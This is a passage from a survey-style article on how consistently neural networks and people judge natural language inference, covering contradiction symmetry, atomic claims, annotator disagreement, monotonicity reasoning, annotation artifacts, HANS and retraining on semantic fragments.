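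Jang and colleagues noticed that the rule failed for some of their data, so they asked three annotators to check each item and kept those where at least two agreed with the rule's conclusion. This probably made most of the remaining labels correct, but they now depend on the annotators' judgement rather than on the other two labels. The 3.5% inconsistency that BECEL reports for the large RoBERTa model on transitivity is therefore closer to an ordinary error rate on selected pairs.

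Blanck and colleagues' network also conformed to the invalid rule in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than it conformed to symmetry, which is valid for ordinary captions. In these cases, a crowdworker had written the hypothesis c as a contradiction, so it may have looked like one whatever the premise was. A high score for obeying a rule doesn't show that a network's predictions depend on the relation that justifies the rule.

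Mathematical text may be a good place to look for symmetry, because mathematicians try to write precisely. For *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) took sentences from abstracts in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and wrote 279 hypotheses for them, including 93 contradictions. They tried to avoid unclear references and anything that required mathematical knowledge. One contradiction pairs a premise in which a problem "is considered" with a hypothesis in which it "is not discussed".

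De Paiva and colleagues tested whether five prompted language models label contradictions symmetrically, and 49 of 495 contradictions failed. The paper's figure of 93 contradictions per model would give a total of 465, so one of its figures must be wrong, but the failure rate is about 10% either way. None of the models was among the leading ones of 2026. Human annotators of an earlier corpus also labelled contradictions asymmetrically, and de Paiva and colleagues consider the models' result better than the annotators'.

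The same study tested whether the model would judge that each sentence entails itself. The model was wrong for only 3 of 2,312 sentences. In one case, it correctly wrote that the two sentences were identical, then concluded that no inference could hold between them and answered "neutral". It seems to have treated "inference" as requiring new information, which is closer to everyday usage than to logic.

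### Splitting a hypothesis into separate claims

Another way to obtain related pairs is to break one hypothesis into parts. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, used a language model to split 1,000 SNLI hypotheses into 3,263 simple claims, which they call atoms. For example, "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee" yields "There are two people who are brothers" and "There are people climbing a tree", among others. Six language models then judged each whole hypothesis and each of its atoms against the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger ignored any atom that the model itself didn't think followed from the hypothesis. They applied three rules:

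- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every atom.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts at least one atom.
- If the premise is neutral to the hypothesis, it is neutral to at least one atom and contradicts none.

The first rule is the transitivity of entailment. The second isn't always valid, because a premise can be compatible with each of two claims but not with both together. "Exactly one of the twins, Ann and Beth, is asleep" contradicts "Ann and Beth are asleep" but is neutral to "Ann is asleep" and "Beth is asleep". Such cases are probably rare among photo captions, but the first rule gives the clearest evidence.

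| Model | Accuracy on whole hypotheses | Consistent, all verdicts | Consistent, entailment verdicts | Consistent, wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 78.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 82.1 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 76.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 46.9 |

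One wrong atom makes a whole example inconsistent, much as a fooling rate counts an example if any of its rewrites changes the verdict. GPT-4o broke the first rule on 11.1% of the hypotheses it judged entailed. Hypotheses averaged just over three atoms, so if errors were independent, the rate per atom would be about 3.5%. That is close to the 3.2% rate at which Blanck and colleagues' network broke the transitivity of entailment. All six models were much less consistent when their overall verdict was wrong, which fits the finding that wrong verdicts also change more often under rewording.

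Srikanth and Rudinger examined 50 inconsistent examples for which GPT-4o had predicted contradiction or neutral. In six, it had wrongly rejected an atom that did follow from the hypothesis, which left the set of atoms incomplete. One hypothesis said that a man was riding on the sidewalk, and GPT-4o correctly labeled it neutral to a premise about a paved trail. But it wrongly predicted that the hypothesis does not entail "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk". Some of these failures may be due to unfamiliar wording, since people rarely write such sentences and Srikanth and Rudinger mention unusual constructions as one source of inconsistency.

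Fine-tuned entailment models show a smaller gap. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) split the hypotheses in SNLI's test set into single claims and derived each overall label from the verdicts on those claims. This lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 92.4% to 91.7%. The overall figures don't support Huang's description of models as substantially worse at judging single claims, but 89% of the hypotheses contained only one claim. If those contributed nothing to the difference, accuracy on the rest fell by about 7 points.

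Training on single claims raised the accuracy of a small DeBERTa from 76.5% to 86.6% on the 149 hypotheses with three claims, but only from 84.2% to 85.9% on the 881 with two. For this comparison, Huang added up each label's probabilities across the claims and chose the label with the highest total. Two clearly entailed claims can then outweigh a contradicted one, although a single contradicted claim should make the whole hypothesis contradicted. The higher accuracy on hypotheses with several claims doesn't show that the model's predictions follow the logical rules relating a hypothesis to its claims.

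Srikanth and Rudinger also studied a related task in which new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For each example, they identified the critical atom, the one that the new information affects most. GPT-4o judged the whole hypothesis correctly in 92.6% of cases and the critical atom in 83.5%. When it misjudged the critical atom, it was still right about the whole hypothesis 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have reached some of those correct answers without working out the fact they depend on. But it had three options for an atom and only two for a whole hypothesis, so it could also have misjudged an atom as unaffected and still chosen the right answer for the hypothesis.

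## How far people obey the same rules

People also misjudge inferences and disagree with each other about labels. If people made the same mistakes about as often as the networks do, those mistakes would be weak evidence that the networks fail to track meaning.

### Agreement on MED's labels

Yanaka and colleagues computed MED's labels from grammar and then paid workers to check them. Three workers judged each of 15,339 candidate pairs, and all three gave the computed label for only 3,354, or 21.9%. The table shows the counts, with column percentages recalculated because some of the paper's percentages are misprints.

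| Workers who gave the computed label | Upward pairs | Downward pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1,069 (14.9%) | 2,285 (28.0%) | 3,354 (21.9%) |
| two | 1,814 (25.3%) | 2,301 (28.2%) | 4,115 (26.8%) |
| one | 2,295 (32.0%) | 1,915 (23.5%) | 4,210 (27.5%) |
| none | 1,998 (27.8%) | 1,652 (20.3%) | 3,650 (23.8%) |

The low figure exaggerates how much people disagree about logic, because workers could also answer "unnatural" if a sentence was ungrammatical or made no sense, and that answer counted as not matching the computed label. For example, a worker could reasonably answer "unnatural" when "Tom doesn't live in Boston" had been changed to "Tom doesn't live in yes".

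The paper doesn't report how many answers were "unnatural", which makes the raw votes hard to interpret. Every candidate pair made a phrase more specific, so the computed label was always entailment in downward positions and non-entailment in upward ones. Individual answers matched this label 54.7% of the time on downward pairs and 42.4% on upward pairs, which adds up to 97.1%. If workers ignored the position and called a share *u* of the pairs unnatural, the two rates would add up to about 100% − *u*. The workers were therefore clearly sensitive to the direction of inference if *u* was 30%, but hardly at all if it was 3%.

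MED's final labels are much cleaner than these votes suggest, because the researchers kept only the pairs with unanimous agreement. Human agreement on those pairs is therefore 100% by construction and can't be used to measure how accurate people are. The workers judged only about half of the final test set. Going by the published label counts, roughly 1,300 of the 4,068 crowdsourced pairs are reversed copies that the researchers labelled themselves. The other 1,314 pairs in the test set came from linguists' publications and earlier test sets.

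### Speed and accuracy on downward sentences

In *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect*, Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska and colleagues (2020) timed people as they judged whether sentences were true. They showed 72 people sentences such as "More than half of the glerbs are fizzda", with made-up words so that nobody could use background knowledge. A second sentence gave the exact percentage. Another 56 people judged similar sentences against pictures of coloured dots.

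| Task | "More than half" | "Fewer than half" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact percentage | 926 ms, 97.7% correct | 1,110 ms, 92.3% correct |
| Picture of dots | 1,655 ms, 86.9% correct | 1,913 ms, 81.8% correct |

People were roughly a fifth of a second slower and five percentage points less accurate with the downward phrase. These scores probably overstate how well the general public would do, since the researchers excluded 18 of the 90 people who did the percentage task. One reason for exclusion was that a person's answers didn't move in the right direction as the percentage rose, so anyone who consistently read "fewer" as "more" would have been excluded.

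Some of the difficulty people have with downward quantifiers might come from negative words in general, not from the reversal of inference. *Measuring the cognitive cost of downward monotonicity by controlling for negative polarity* (Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky, 2019) compared quantifiers such as "few" with expressions containing negative adjectives such as "small", which don't reverse entailment. Both slowed people down, but the downward quantifiers slowed them more. In a related experiment with 22 Hebrew speakers, reported in *The processing cost of Downward Entailingness* (Grodzinsky, Agmon and colleagues), true sentences took 125 ms longer with "fewer" than with "more", and false ones took 68 ms longer. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.8% on the true sentences and from 88.5% to 85.6% on the false ones.

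Understanding a downward sentence is easier than drawing an inference from one. Bart Geurts and Frans van der Slik tested inferences in 2005 with sentences that contained two quantifiers. One of their patterns would give an argument like this:

- At most two teams played against more than three European clubs.
- All the Spanish clubs were European.
- So at most two teams played against more than three Spanish clubs.

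The argument is valid, because any team that played more than three Spanish clubs also played more than three European ones. Sippel and Szymanik (2018), in *Monotonicity and the Complexity of Reasoning with Quantifiers*, list the percentage of correct answers for twelve valid patterns:

| First quantifier | Followed by "more than" | Followed by "fewer than" |
|---|---|---|
| at least | 96 | 53 |
| every | 91 | 71 |
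| most | 91 | 62 |
| some | 87 | 60 |
| no | 53 | 73 |
| at most | 38 | 36 |

People averaged 91% on the four patterns with two upward quantifiers and 56% on the other eight. They evidently find downward inferences hard when they must also track a second quantifier. Still, their errors differ from those of a network that ignores the quantifiers. It would treat every position as upward, so it would score 100% on "no" followed by "fewer than", where two reversals cancel, and 0% on "every" followed by "fewer than". People scored 73% and 71% respectively. Every argument in the table is valid, so people who tend to say "no" when confused could also score below 50% without misunderstanding "at most".

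Sippel and Szymanik predicted these scores by starting at 100 and subtracting a penalty for each difficulty: a downward quantifier, two quantifiers with different directions, or a first quantifier that reverses the second. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.94. They admit that the penalties may look somewhat post hoc, and there were only twelve patterns to test them on. For instance, a mismatch in direction seems to matter after "no" but not after "at most".

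The words "ever" and "any" occur mainly in downward contexts and so signal the direction of inference, but they didn't help people in any of three experiments in *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, by Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree. The experiments used inferences such as the one from "Almost no campers have ever had a sunburn or caught a cold" to "Almost no campers have caught a cold". The extra words also slowed reading at the point where readers had to draw the inference.

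People may be better at noticing bad inferences than at judging them on request. In *Evidence of accurate logical reasoning in online sentence comprehension*, Dąbkowski and Feiman (2021) timed 400 people as they read short stories line by line. In a typical story, scientists found that none of the spotted rats loved a new food, and a later line began "Now that they knew that none of the spotted rats loved the food". The earlier line could instead be about "rats" or "male spotted rats", and "all", "some" or "not all" could replace "none" in both lines.

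This is close to MoNLI's design. Going from "rats" to "spotted rats" is valid under "all" and "none" but not under "some" and "not all", while going from "male spotted rats" to "spotted rats" is valid only under "some" and "not all". People took longer to read lines that didn't follow, although reading was their only task. Each change of noun was valid under two quantifiers and invalid under the other two, so unfamiliar wording alone can't explain the delay. The average delay doesn't show how often any one reader noticed the problem, but it suggests that people register the direction of inference in ordinary comprehension.

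### Contradictions and the same event

Human labels also break the symmetry of contradiction. SICK, a corpus of nearly 10,000 pairs based on simplified photo captions, has contradictions that annotators labelled neutral when the sentences were in the other order. Its annotators saw one example of each label and didn't know that the sentences came from photos, so they had to decide for themselves whether two sentences described the same event. They labelled "A woman is carrying a bag" and its exact denial as neutral, which makes sense only if the sentences describe different women.

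Annotators who consistently assume that the two sentences describe one woman will label them a contradiction in both orders, and those who consistently assume two women will label them neutral in both. The asymmetry arises when people assume one woman in one order and two in the other, which can easily happen if they judge the orders separately.

*Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to remove this ambiguity. The researchers asked 12 graduate students to relabel 224 SICK pairs in both orders and explain each answer. They told the students to treat the first sentence as a photo caption and to assume that a man in red pants in one sentence was the same man in red pants in the other. The students' labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases, and their average agreement with each other was 73%.

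The instructions didn't settle every case. Some students marked "Two sumo ringers are fighting" and "A man is riding a water toy in the water" as a contradiction because the people and activities were completely different. Kalouli and colleagues consider the pair neutral, since nothing links the two events. SNLI often labels such pairs as contradictions, so a network trained on it may give answers that match its training labels but that these researchers would mark wrong.

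Individuals can be inconsistent too. All 12 students judged a smaller set of pairs in both orders. Four of them said that "A white dog is standing on a hill covered by grass" contradicts "A dog is standing on the side of a mountain", but only two said so when the sentences were swapped, so at least two students broke the symmetry rule on this pair.

The order of the two sentences also affected agreement on entailment. All twelve people accepted that a dog sprinting in the water is running in the water. With the sentences swapped, three accepted the inference and nine called it neutral. People who agree unanimously on a pair may therefore disagree when it is reversed, which is a reason for some caution about MED's reversed pairs.

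Kalouli and colleagues then marked which pairs had features that they suspected of causing trouble. The table gives the average percentage agreement.

| Feature | Pairs with it | Pairs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell whether the events or things are the same | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| Vague or loosely defined words | 59.6 | 77.2 |
| Quantifier in the hypothesis | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 90.5 | 71.3 |

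The difference was statistically significant for negation but not for quantifiers. Agreement was highest on negated pairs because most of them were simple denials, such as "Nobody is holding a hedgehog" and "Someone is holding a hedgehog". These are easier than MoNLI's negated pairs because they don't require reversing an inference between a general and a specific noun. But they show that the word "not" in a short sentence doesn't by itself confuse people.

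### Disagreement that clearer instructions don't remove

In a later experiment, reported in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave 100 pairs from SICK and SNLI to three teams of three students. Each team had different instructions. The researchers considered half of the pairs clear-cut and the other half controversial.

| Instructions | Agreement on clear-cut pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs |
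|---|---|---|
| Adapted from SNLI | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Improved version | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| Almost none | 50.8 | 38.9 |

Instructions seem to matter a lot, though with only three people per team, some of the difference could come from who was on each team. The team with almost no instructions found the task easiest and agreed least, presumably because its members didn't notice that they were using different standards. Even with the best instructions, agreement on the controversial pairs was only 52.5%. Kalouli and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski that found that disagreements persist when researchers collect more ratings and give annotators more context.

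Expertise and precise text reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. In 2025, de Paiva and colleagues had mathematicians judge 89 pairs that GPT-4 had written from mathematical abstracts, and the mathematicians agreed on 80. In the group's own hand-written pairs, one source of disagreement was the word "resemble". If some axioms "resemble those for monoidal Abelian categories", one reader may take them to be almost the same axioms, while another may infer that they must be different. The two readers can then give opposite labels to the claim that the axioms are the same, though neither has made a logical mistake.

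### Whether human error explains the networks' errors

Disputed labels put a limit on the score that a good network can reach, but they can't turn a good network into one that is nearly always wrong. Suppose that a network judges a share *q* of pairs correctly on a test with two labels, and that a share *e* of the labels are wrong, independently of the network's mistakes. Then:

measured accuracy = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

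BERT scored 94.4% on MoNLI's affirmative pairs. In MultiNLI, individual workers departed from the majority label 11.3% of the time. If that share of the labels on MoNLI's negated pairs were wrong, and BERT were as good on those pairs as on the affirmative ones, it would score about 84%. It actually scored 2.2%, which is lower than the 5.6% it would have scored if every one of those labels were wrong.

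The same is true of the pairs that people checked directly. BERT got 21.2% of MED's crowdsourced downward pairs right, or about 604 of 2,850. All three workers had agreed on entailment for some 1,871 of those pairs. Even if all of BERT's correct answers were among these, it would have got only 32% of them right.

Models' errors on MED's more intricate pairs are easier to excuse, because people find similar inferences hard too. "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors" has the same structure as the arguments with "no" and "fewer than", which people got wrong 27% of the time. But people who find an inference hard give mixed answers, and their lowest score in that experiment was 36%. BERT's score of 2.2% reflects a systematic error and doesn't look like uncertainty.

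A human baseline for flips under rewording would give one person both wordings at different times. Agreement rates don't provide this, because they compare different people on the same pair, whereas a fooling rate compares a network with itself. Someone who thinks that a hill is not a mountain will disagree with other annotators but can still give the same answer to every paraphrase. Some students broke the symmetry rule, which suggests that people would sometimes change their answers too.

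Some of the networks' flips probably involve borderline pairs on which people would waver too. Wrong labels can't cause a flip, because the test compares two of the network's own predictions. Tiredness and inattention can't either, because a network running normally gives the same prediction each time it receives the same sentences. So when its prediction changes between two hypotheses that annotators call equivalent, the change in wording must be the cause.

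## What the training data contain

Gaps in BERT's training data might explain its errors on MoNLI's negated pairs, but disputed labels can't. Testing whether a model has learned that negation reverses the direction of entailment usually requires pairs with a negation in both sentences, and SNLI has only 38. Geiger and colleagues counted about 18,000 such pairs in MultiNLI, or 4% of the corpus, but adding them to BERT's training data hardly changed its MoNLI scores.

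### Negations that rarely matter

Most of those 18,000 pairs probably involve no reversal. Yanaka and colleagues found 1,700 pairs in MultiNLI's training set with "no" or "never" in both sentences, but only 77 downward inferences in the entire set. One of the 77 goes from "No racin' on the Range" to "No horse racing is allowed on the Range", which is valid because horse racing is a kind of racing.

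*An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev et al., 2020) includes a different MultiNLI pair, in which both sentences describe a broadcaster that runs advertisements but insists it is "not commercial". A network that ignores "not" in both sentences still labels this pair correctly.

The 77 pairs are about one in 5,100 of the 392,702 training pairs. A network that got all 77 wrong would lose only 0.02 percentage points of training accuracy, so training barely penalises it for never learning the reversal. Yanaka and colleagues don't explain how they identified the pairs, so the true number may be higher.

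Yanaka and colleagues suggest that downward inferences are rare because they often sound odd in conversation. Their example, which adds an "or" to "I saw a dog", is an upward inference, but the suggestion is plausible. A crowdworker who reads "No dogs are allowed" is unlikely to write "No small dogs are allowed", because that would suggest that large dogs might be allowed.

Hossain and colleagues measured how common negation is and how often it affects the label. They read 100 pairs with negation from each corpus and called a negation unimportant if removing it would not change the label. The table gives percentages.

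| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that contain a negation | 1.2 | 22.6 |
| Unimportant negations, entailment pairs | 38 | 78 |
| Unimportant negations, contradiction pairs | 24 | 24 |
| Unimportant negations, neutral pairs | 93 | 83 |
| Unimportant negations, all pairs | 48 | 52 |

SNLI has few negations because it is based on photo captions, which describe what a photo shows. Negations are about as common in MultiNLI as in ordinary English, where the share of sentences with a negation ranged from 9% in Wikipedia to 30% in written conversations. In RTE, which combines several older entailment competitions, 76% of the negations were unimportant.

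In MultiNLI, negation mattered mainly in contradictions, where one sentence often denies the other, as in "I don't care" and "I care". When a negated phrase had a counterpart in the other sentence, the counterpart also had a negation in two-thirds of the entailment pairs but in only 3% of the contradictions. The samples were small, but they suggest that a model could do well on MultiNLI with a simple rule of predicting contradiction if only one sentence has a negation and ignoring negation if both do. On MoNLI's negated pairs, where both sentences contain "not", this rule gives the same answers as ignoring "not". That would explain why 18,000 more pairs with negation made so little difference.

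The standard benchmark doesn't reveal models' trouble with negation. RoBERTa scored 87.9% on MultiNLI's development pairs and 88.0% on those with negation. Hossain and colleagues then took 500 pairs each from MultiNLI and SNLI, added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and had annotators label the results. On the new MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa scored 66.7% and BERT scored 63.9%, down from BERT's 83.2% on the original development pairs. On the new SNLI pairs, RoBERTa scored 51.9% and BERT 44.4%, both below the 56.5% that would result from always giving the most common label.

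Some of the new labels are debatable, since annotators agreed less often on the MultiNLI pairs than on the others. But a drop of about 20 points on a corpus with a normal amount of negation suggests that the number of negations matters less than how they affect the label. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco report the same pattern in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, which covers eight corpora for six language tasks. Those corpora contain few negations, many of them unimportant, and models are less accurate where the negations matter.

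### Clues in the hypothesis

The corpora also contain shortcuts that let a network predict many labels without comparing the two sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% for the genres in the training data and 52.3% for the others. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

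Other researchers have also found clues to the correct label in the hypotheses. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) notes that Adam Poliak and colleagues trained hypothesis-only models on ten NLI datasets in 2018, and that on six of them the models did better than always guessing the most common label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) trained the neural network ELECTRA-Small on SNLI. It scored 89.4% with the premise and 61.6% without it.

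The clues come from the ways that crowdworkers wrote hypotheses quickly:

- For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and exact numbers with vague ones.
- For neutral, they added details that the premise left open, such as "tall", "favorite" or a purpose.
- For contradiction, they used negation words, or words like "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photo.

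The example in SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns. "Animal" and "outdoors" both come from its entailed hypothesis and became strong signs of entailment. Its neutral hypothesis added a purpose for the action described.

No single word reveals the label of many examples, so the classifier has to combine many weak clues. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in each corpus, none occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's.

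The length of a hypothesis is another clue to its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and about half of those with at most five are entailed.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

Workers could also write an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed about 96% of the time.

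McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether networks rely on this clue. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, but half of the hypotheses don't follow. The test set covers three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made from the premise's words. This wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
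- Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise. This wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise. This wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, and each verb occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI in every grammatical pattern they used it in. Like MED, HANS has only the labels entailment and non-entailment. The table shows how many MultiNLI training pairs support or contradict each shortcut, and BERT's accuracy on HANS after training on MultiNLI.

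| Shortcut | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | BERT, entailed (%) | BERT, not entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98 | 16 |

The counts for lexical overlap include those for subsequences, which include those for constituents. Even the 261 contradicting pairs do little to train a network out of the overlap shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A network can handle those with a second shortcut that predicts contradiction whenever a negation in the premise is missing from the hypothesis.

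BERT got about half of the pairs right when the hypothesis came from a clause introduced by a word like "if" or "unless", but none when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

People also found HANS difficult, but they made different errors from the models. Crowdworkers averaged 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the non-entailed pairs, so they showed no sign of accepting a hypothesis because it shared words with the premise. McCoy and colleagues had excluded more than half of the participants for failing simple control questions, so the overall human score is less informative than the similarity between these two averages. Three linguists averaged 97%.

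Overlap between the two sentences can also hint at the label in newer corpora. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a corpus about Southeast Asian culture and measures this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Even after filtering to reduce the problem, average overlap was 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral. A rule that used only overlap reached an F1 score of 54% on the standard set and 40% on a harder one.

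### Errors that the shortcuts predict

A network that relies on one of these shortcuts should make particular errors on the monotonicity and rewording tests. The correct label for each pair in the table is entailment, and the cells show what each shortcut predicts.

| Shortcut | "not holding plants" → "not holding flowers" | "Every man sang" → "Every man sang or danced" | Paraphrase of an entailed hypothesis |
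|---|---|---|---|
| A negation word means contradiction | contradiction | no error | contradiction if the paraphrase adds a negation word |
| High overlap means entailment, new words mean neutral | same label as for the reversed pair | neutral | neutral if the paraphrase adds new words |
| A general or short hypothesis means entailment, a specific or long one means neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral if the paraphrase is longer or more specific |

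Word overlap can't explain BERT's score of 2.2% on MoNLI. Changing "plants" to "flowers" gives the same overlap as changing "flowers" to "plants", so a model that used only overlap would label both pairs alike and score at most 50%. The negation shortcut could explain the score, but the ScoNe results are evidence against it, at least for DeBERTa. The preference for general words fits best, because a model with that preference would predict neutral for the valid inference and entailment for the invalid one, getting both wrong.

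Adding a modifier under "not" lowers the overlap and lengthens the hypothesis. A model using either the overlap or the length shortcut should therefore label the step from "not holding flowers" to "not holding red flowers" as neutral, although it is an entailment. BERT made many errors that fit this prediction, scoring 18.8% on MED's downward pairs that don't depend on word relations.

Overlap and length both predict BERT's errors when MED's hypotheses add an "or" in an upward position, so those errors aren't evidence for one shortcut over the other. HANS has the opposite case, where the "or" is in the premise. BERT got just 1% of these pairs right because it almost always made inferences like "The athletes mentioned the author" from "The judges resigned, or the athletes mentioned the author". Both shortcuts predict this error too.

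The flips that Arakelyan and colleagues found only partly fit the predictions. Most of the changed entailment verdicts became neutral, as expected if new words lower the overlap. But rewrites changed contradiction verdicts almost as often, and about a third of the changed ones became entailment, which a loss of overlap doesn't explain. A network that compared meanings imperfectly would also change many borderline entailments to neutral, so even the flips from entailment to neutral are weak evidence of a shortcut.

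A more direct test adds a clause that is always true. Aakanksha Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to hypotheses, which lowers their word overlap with the premise without changing the label. As McCoy and colleagues note, Naik's team found signs that models rely on overlap. The team also added "and false is not true", and Hossain and colleagues report that the models handled this poorly too. Neither clause changes the hypothesis's meaning, but both sound very unnatural, which could explain some of the errors.

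### Whether models use the clues

A network could learn a correlation in its training data, but the presence of the correlation doesn't show that it did. Jaimes argues that accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% on SNLI probably relies on spurious correlations, because a model can reach 61.6% without seeing the premise. But that model was trained separately, and a network that sees the premise might label the same pairs correctly by comparing the two sentences.

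Gururangan and colleagues tested three networks on the pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best, DIIN, scored 72.7% on these pairs in SNLI and 93.4% on the rest. A network that relied only on the same clues as the classifier would have scored 0% on the first group, so DIIN must have used the premise for many of them. The gap suggests that the clues helped, but pairs with misleading hypotheses may also be harder for other reasons.

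Changing the input gives better evidence of what a network uses. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) swapped related words between the premise and hypothesis of SNLI training pairs. For example, swapping "a footbridge" in the premise with "a bridge" in the hypothesis changed the correct label from entailment to neutral. ESIM scored 89.8% on the original pairs but only 31.5% on swapped pairs whose label had changed. It often predicted the old label, probably because most of the words were the same.

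Memorised word pairs explain some of the networks' behaviour. A contradiction based on opposites such as "sunset" and "sunrise" is still a contradiction when the two words are swapped, and ESIM labelled 93.3% of these swapped pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 60.0% when the two words had never occurred in that order in training. For general and specific words, however, unfamiliar pairs were no harder than the others. ESIM had apparently learned something about which words are more general, in addition to memorising pairs and their usual labels.

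The most thorough recent test is Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026). They used a language model to propose surface features in MultiNLI, then kept ten that reliably predicted a label, including three kinds of word overlap and a negation in the hypothesis. A language model then edited sentences to remove each feature while preserving the correct label. If removing a feature lowered a network's probability for the associated label by more than a small threshold, they concluded that the network used that feature.

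BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of contradiction were about ten times as high when it was present. RoBERTa also did not use three other clues to contradiction that BERT used. A strong correlation in the corpus therefore does not reliably show that a particular network depends on it.

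In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct label, which could lower the average probability by a few points even if the network didn't use the feature. The threshold was only three points, so small effects are hard to interpret. Edits also removed several features at once when they occurred together, so each feature's effect may be smaller than it appears.

A finding of no effect can also mislead. In tests with the same method, sentiment classifiers showed no reliance on any of the 13 word clues that could be tested, even though sentiment words largely determine the answer in that task. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this a success, because such words are legitimate evidence. But a classifier that depends on positive words will give the same answer if an edit replaces a positive word with a positive phrase.

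Older architectures still show the overlap problem in newer training runs. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT scored about 52% on HANS, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while their RoBERTa scored 74.5%. Both were trained on MultiNLI, so the corpus alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on overlap. RoBERTa's additional pretraining may have helped it learn more from the few pairs where the shortcut fails. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments with deleted nouns suggest that recent language models also make some use of MultiNLI's clues.

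Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh go further in *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*. They argue that a model whose accuracy collapses on new pairs never learned the task, because the task is the same whichever dataset the pairs come from. This is a reasonable description of BERT on HANS, but it doesn't explain why BERT failed. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. BERT does well on grammar tests that require it to tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed when it got 0% on pairs that swapped them, but training on MultiNLI had done little to make it use that information when judging an inference.

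## Retraining experiments

If BERT gets downward inferences wrong because MultiNLI has only 77 of them, training it on thousands more should solve the problem. To show that it does, the retrained model must score higher on downward inferences, stay accurate on the original benchmark, and also improve on words and sentence structures that the added examples lacked. The networks in these experiments all date from 2020 or earlier.

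### Inoculation and semantic fragments

In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2020), Richardson, Hu and colleagues retrained networks on artificial data. A semantic fragment is a small part of English with exact rules, so a program can generate and label sentence pairs without human judges. Six of their eight fragments cover basic logic, such as negation, counting and conditionals. For example, "Dave has only visited Israel" entails "Dave didn't visit Russia". The other two cover monotonicity, with a vocabulary of about 100 words. The simpler of these has 5 quantifiers and at most one relative clause per sentence, and the harder has 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses.

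They used a version of inoculation, the retraining test by Liu and colleagues, with between 50 and 3,000 new examples. For each number of examples, they trained several versions of the network with different settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the version M with the highest average score:

(accuracy of M on the fragment + accuracy of M on the original benchmark) / 2

A version that scores 99% on the fragment and 70% on the benchmark would therefore rank below one that scores 95% and 83%. They call this "lossless inoculation" because it favours versions that retain their performance on the original task. The table gives the results after retraining, in percent.

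| Network | Logic, average of six | Monotonicity, average of two | MultiNLI | Change on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 83.7 | −1.3 |
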